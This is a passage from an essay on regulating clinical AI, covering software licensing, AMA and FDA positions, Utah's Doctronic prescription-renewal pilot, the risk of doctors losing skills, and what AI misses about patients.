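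If the software were licensed, the authorities could suspend its licence and stop every copy at once. But software can't be relied on to detect an unfamiliar case, so the licence should be limited to a specified task, group of patients and version. Such a licence would closely resemble the FDA's existing authorisations for medical devices.

Some doctors oppose licensing AI at all. The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution proposed by the physician Roxanne Tyroch, would have the AMA write model legislation to stop AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care. A second model law would bar the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

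The FDA has moved slowly. In its draft guidance of January 2025, the agency assumed that people interpret an AI device's output and make the clinical decisions. New guidance in January 2026 put autonomous agents under FDA regulation, but by June the agency had cleared no autonomous prescribing service, according to LaRocco and colleagues. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. In mid-November the agency was still weighing whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, according to Bettelheim. For now, loosening the limits in stages depends on states, hospitals and developers.

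### The case for stopping short

Moving back down requires doctors who can take over. If the invented clinic automates everything and its radiologist leaves, it will have nobody to spend 233 hours a month reading X-rays, so when errors rise it can't return to draft only. Any remaining doctors may also be out of practice. Partridge interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, and they described building their judgment by making many decisions themselves. They thought AI could help inexperienced clinicians most, but that it takes experience to notice when the AI is wrong.

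These are opinions, not measurements of lost skill. A hospital could also protect its doctors' skills by having them read some cases without AI, but that costs money, and managers tend to cut this kind of expense once the software has performed well for a few years.

Commercial pressure also mostly favours wider permissions. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs and has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Utah officials have about 40 more pilot proposals to consider. Medicare's proposed payment category for software, which would include retinal screening AI, could add to the pressure. Holland & Knight warn that paying a fee for each use of a product that costs almost nothing to run again could increase use and spending without a clear benefit to patients. Utah's removal of a drug shows that permissions can be narrowed, but it was a small step, and doctors were still reviewing every renewal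 when the state reported it. Reversing permissions for a service that thousands of patients rely on would be much harder, so the committee should set the conditions for reversal before the service grows.

The last objection is that no one would be left who knows the patient. One GP told Partridge that AI "can't put the lesion into the context of the patient", and a skin imaging specialist listed things an image leaves out, such as whether a mole is itchy or rough. The woman's X-ray likewise didn't show her cough. Better software could ask about such symptoms, and Doctronic's system already questions patients before it renews a drug. It could also read the medical record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to each patient's health record, and the state now lists better record requirements among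 its improvements to the pilot. Many patients see a different doctor at each visit, and a system that has read their whole record might know more about them than that doctor does. But if a patient who says she is fine has lost several kilos, the system couldn't notice unless somebody had weighed her.
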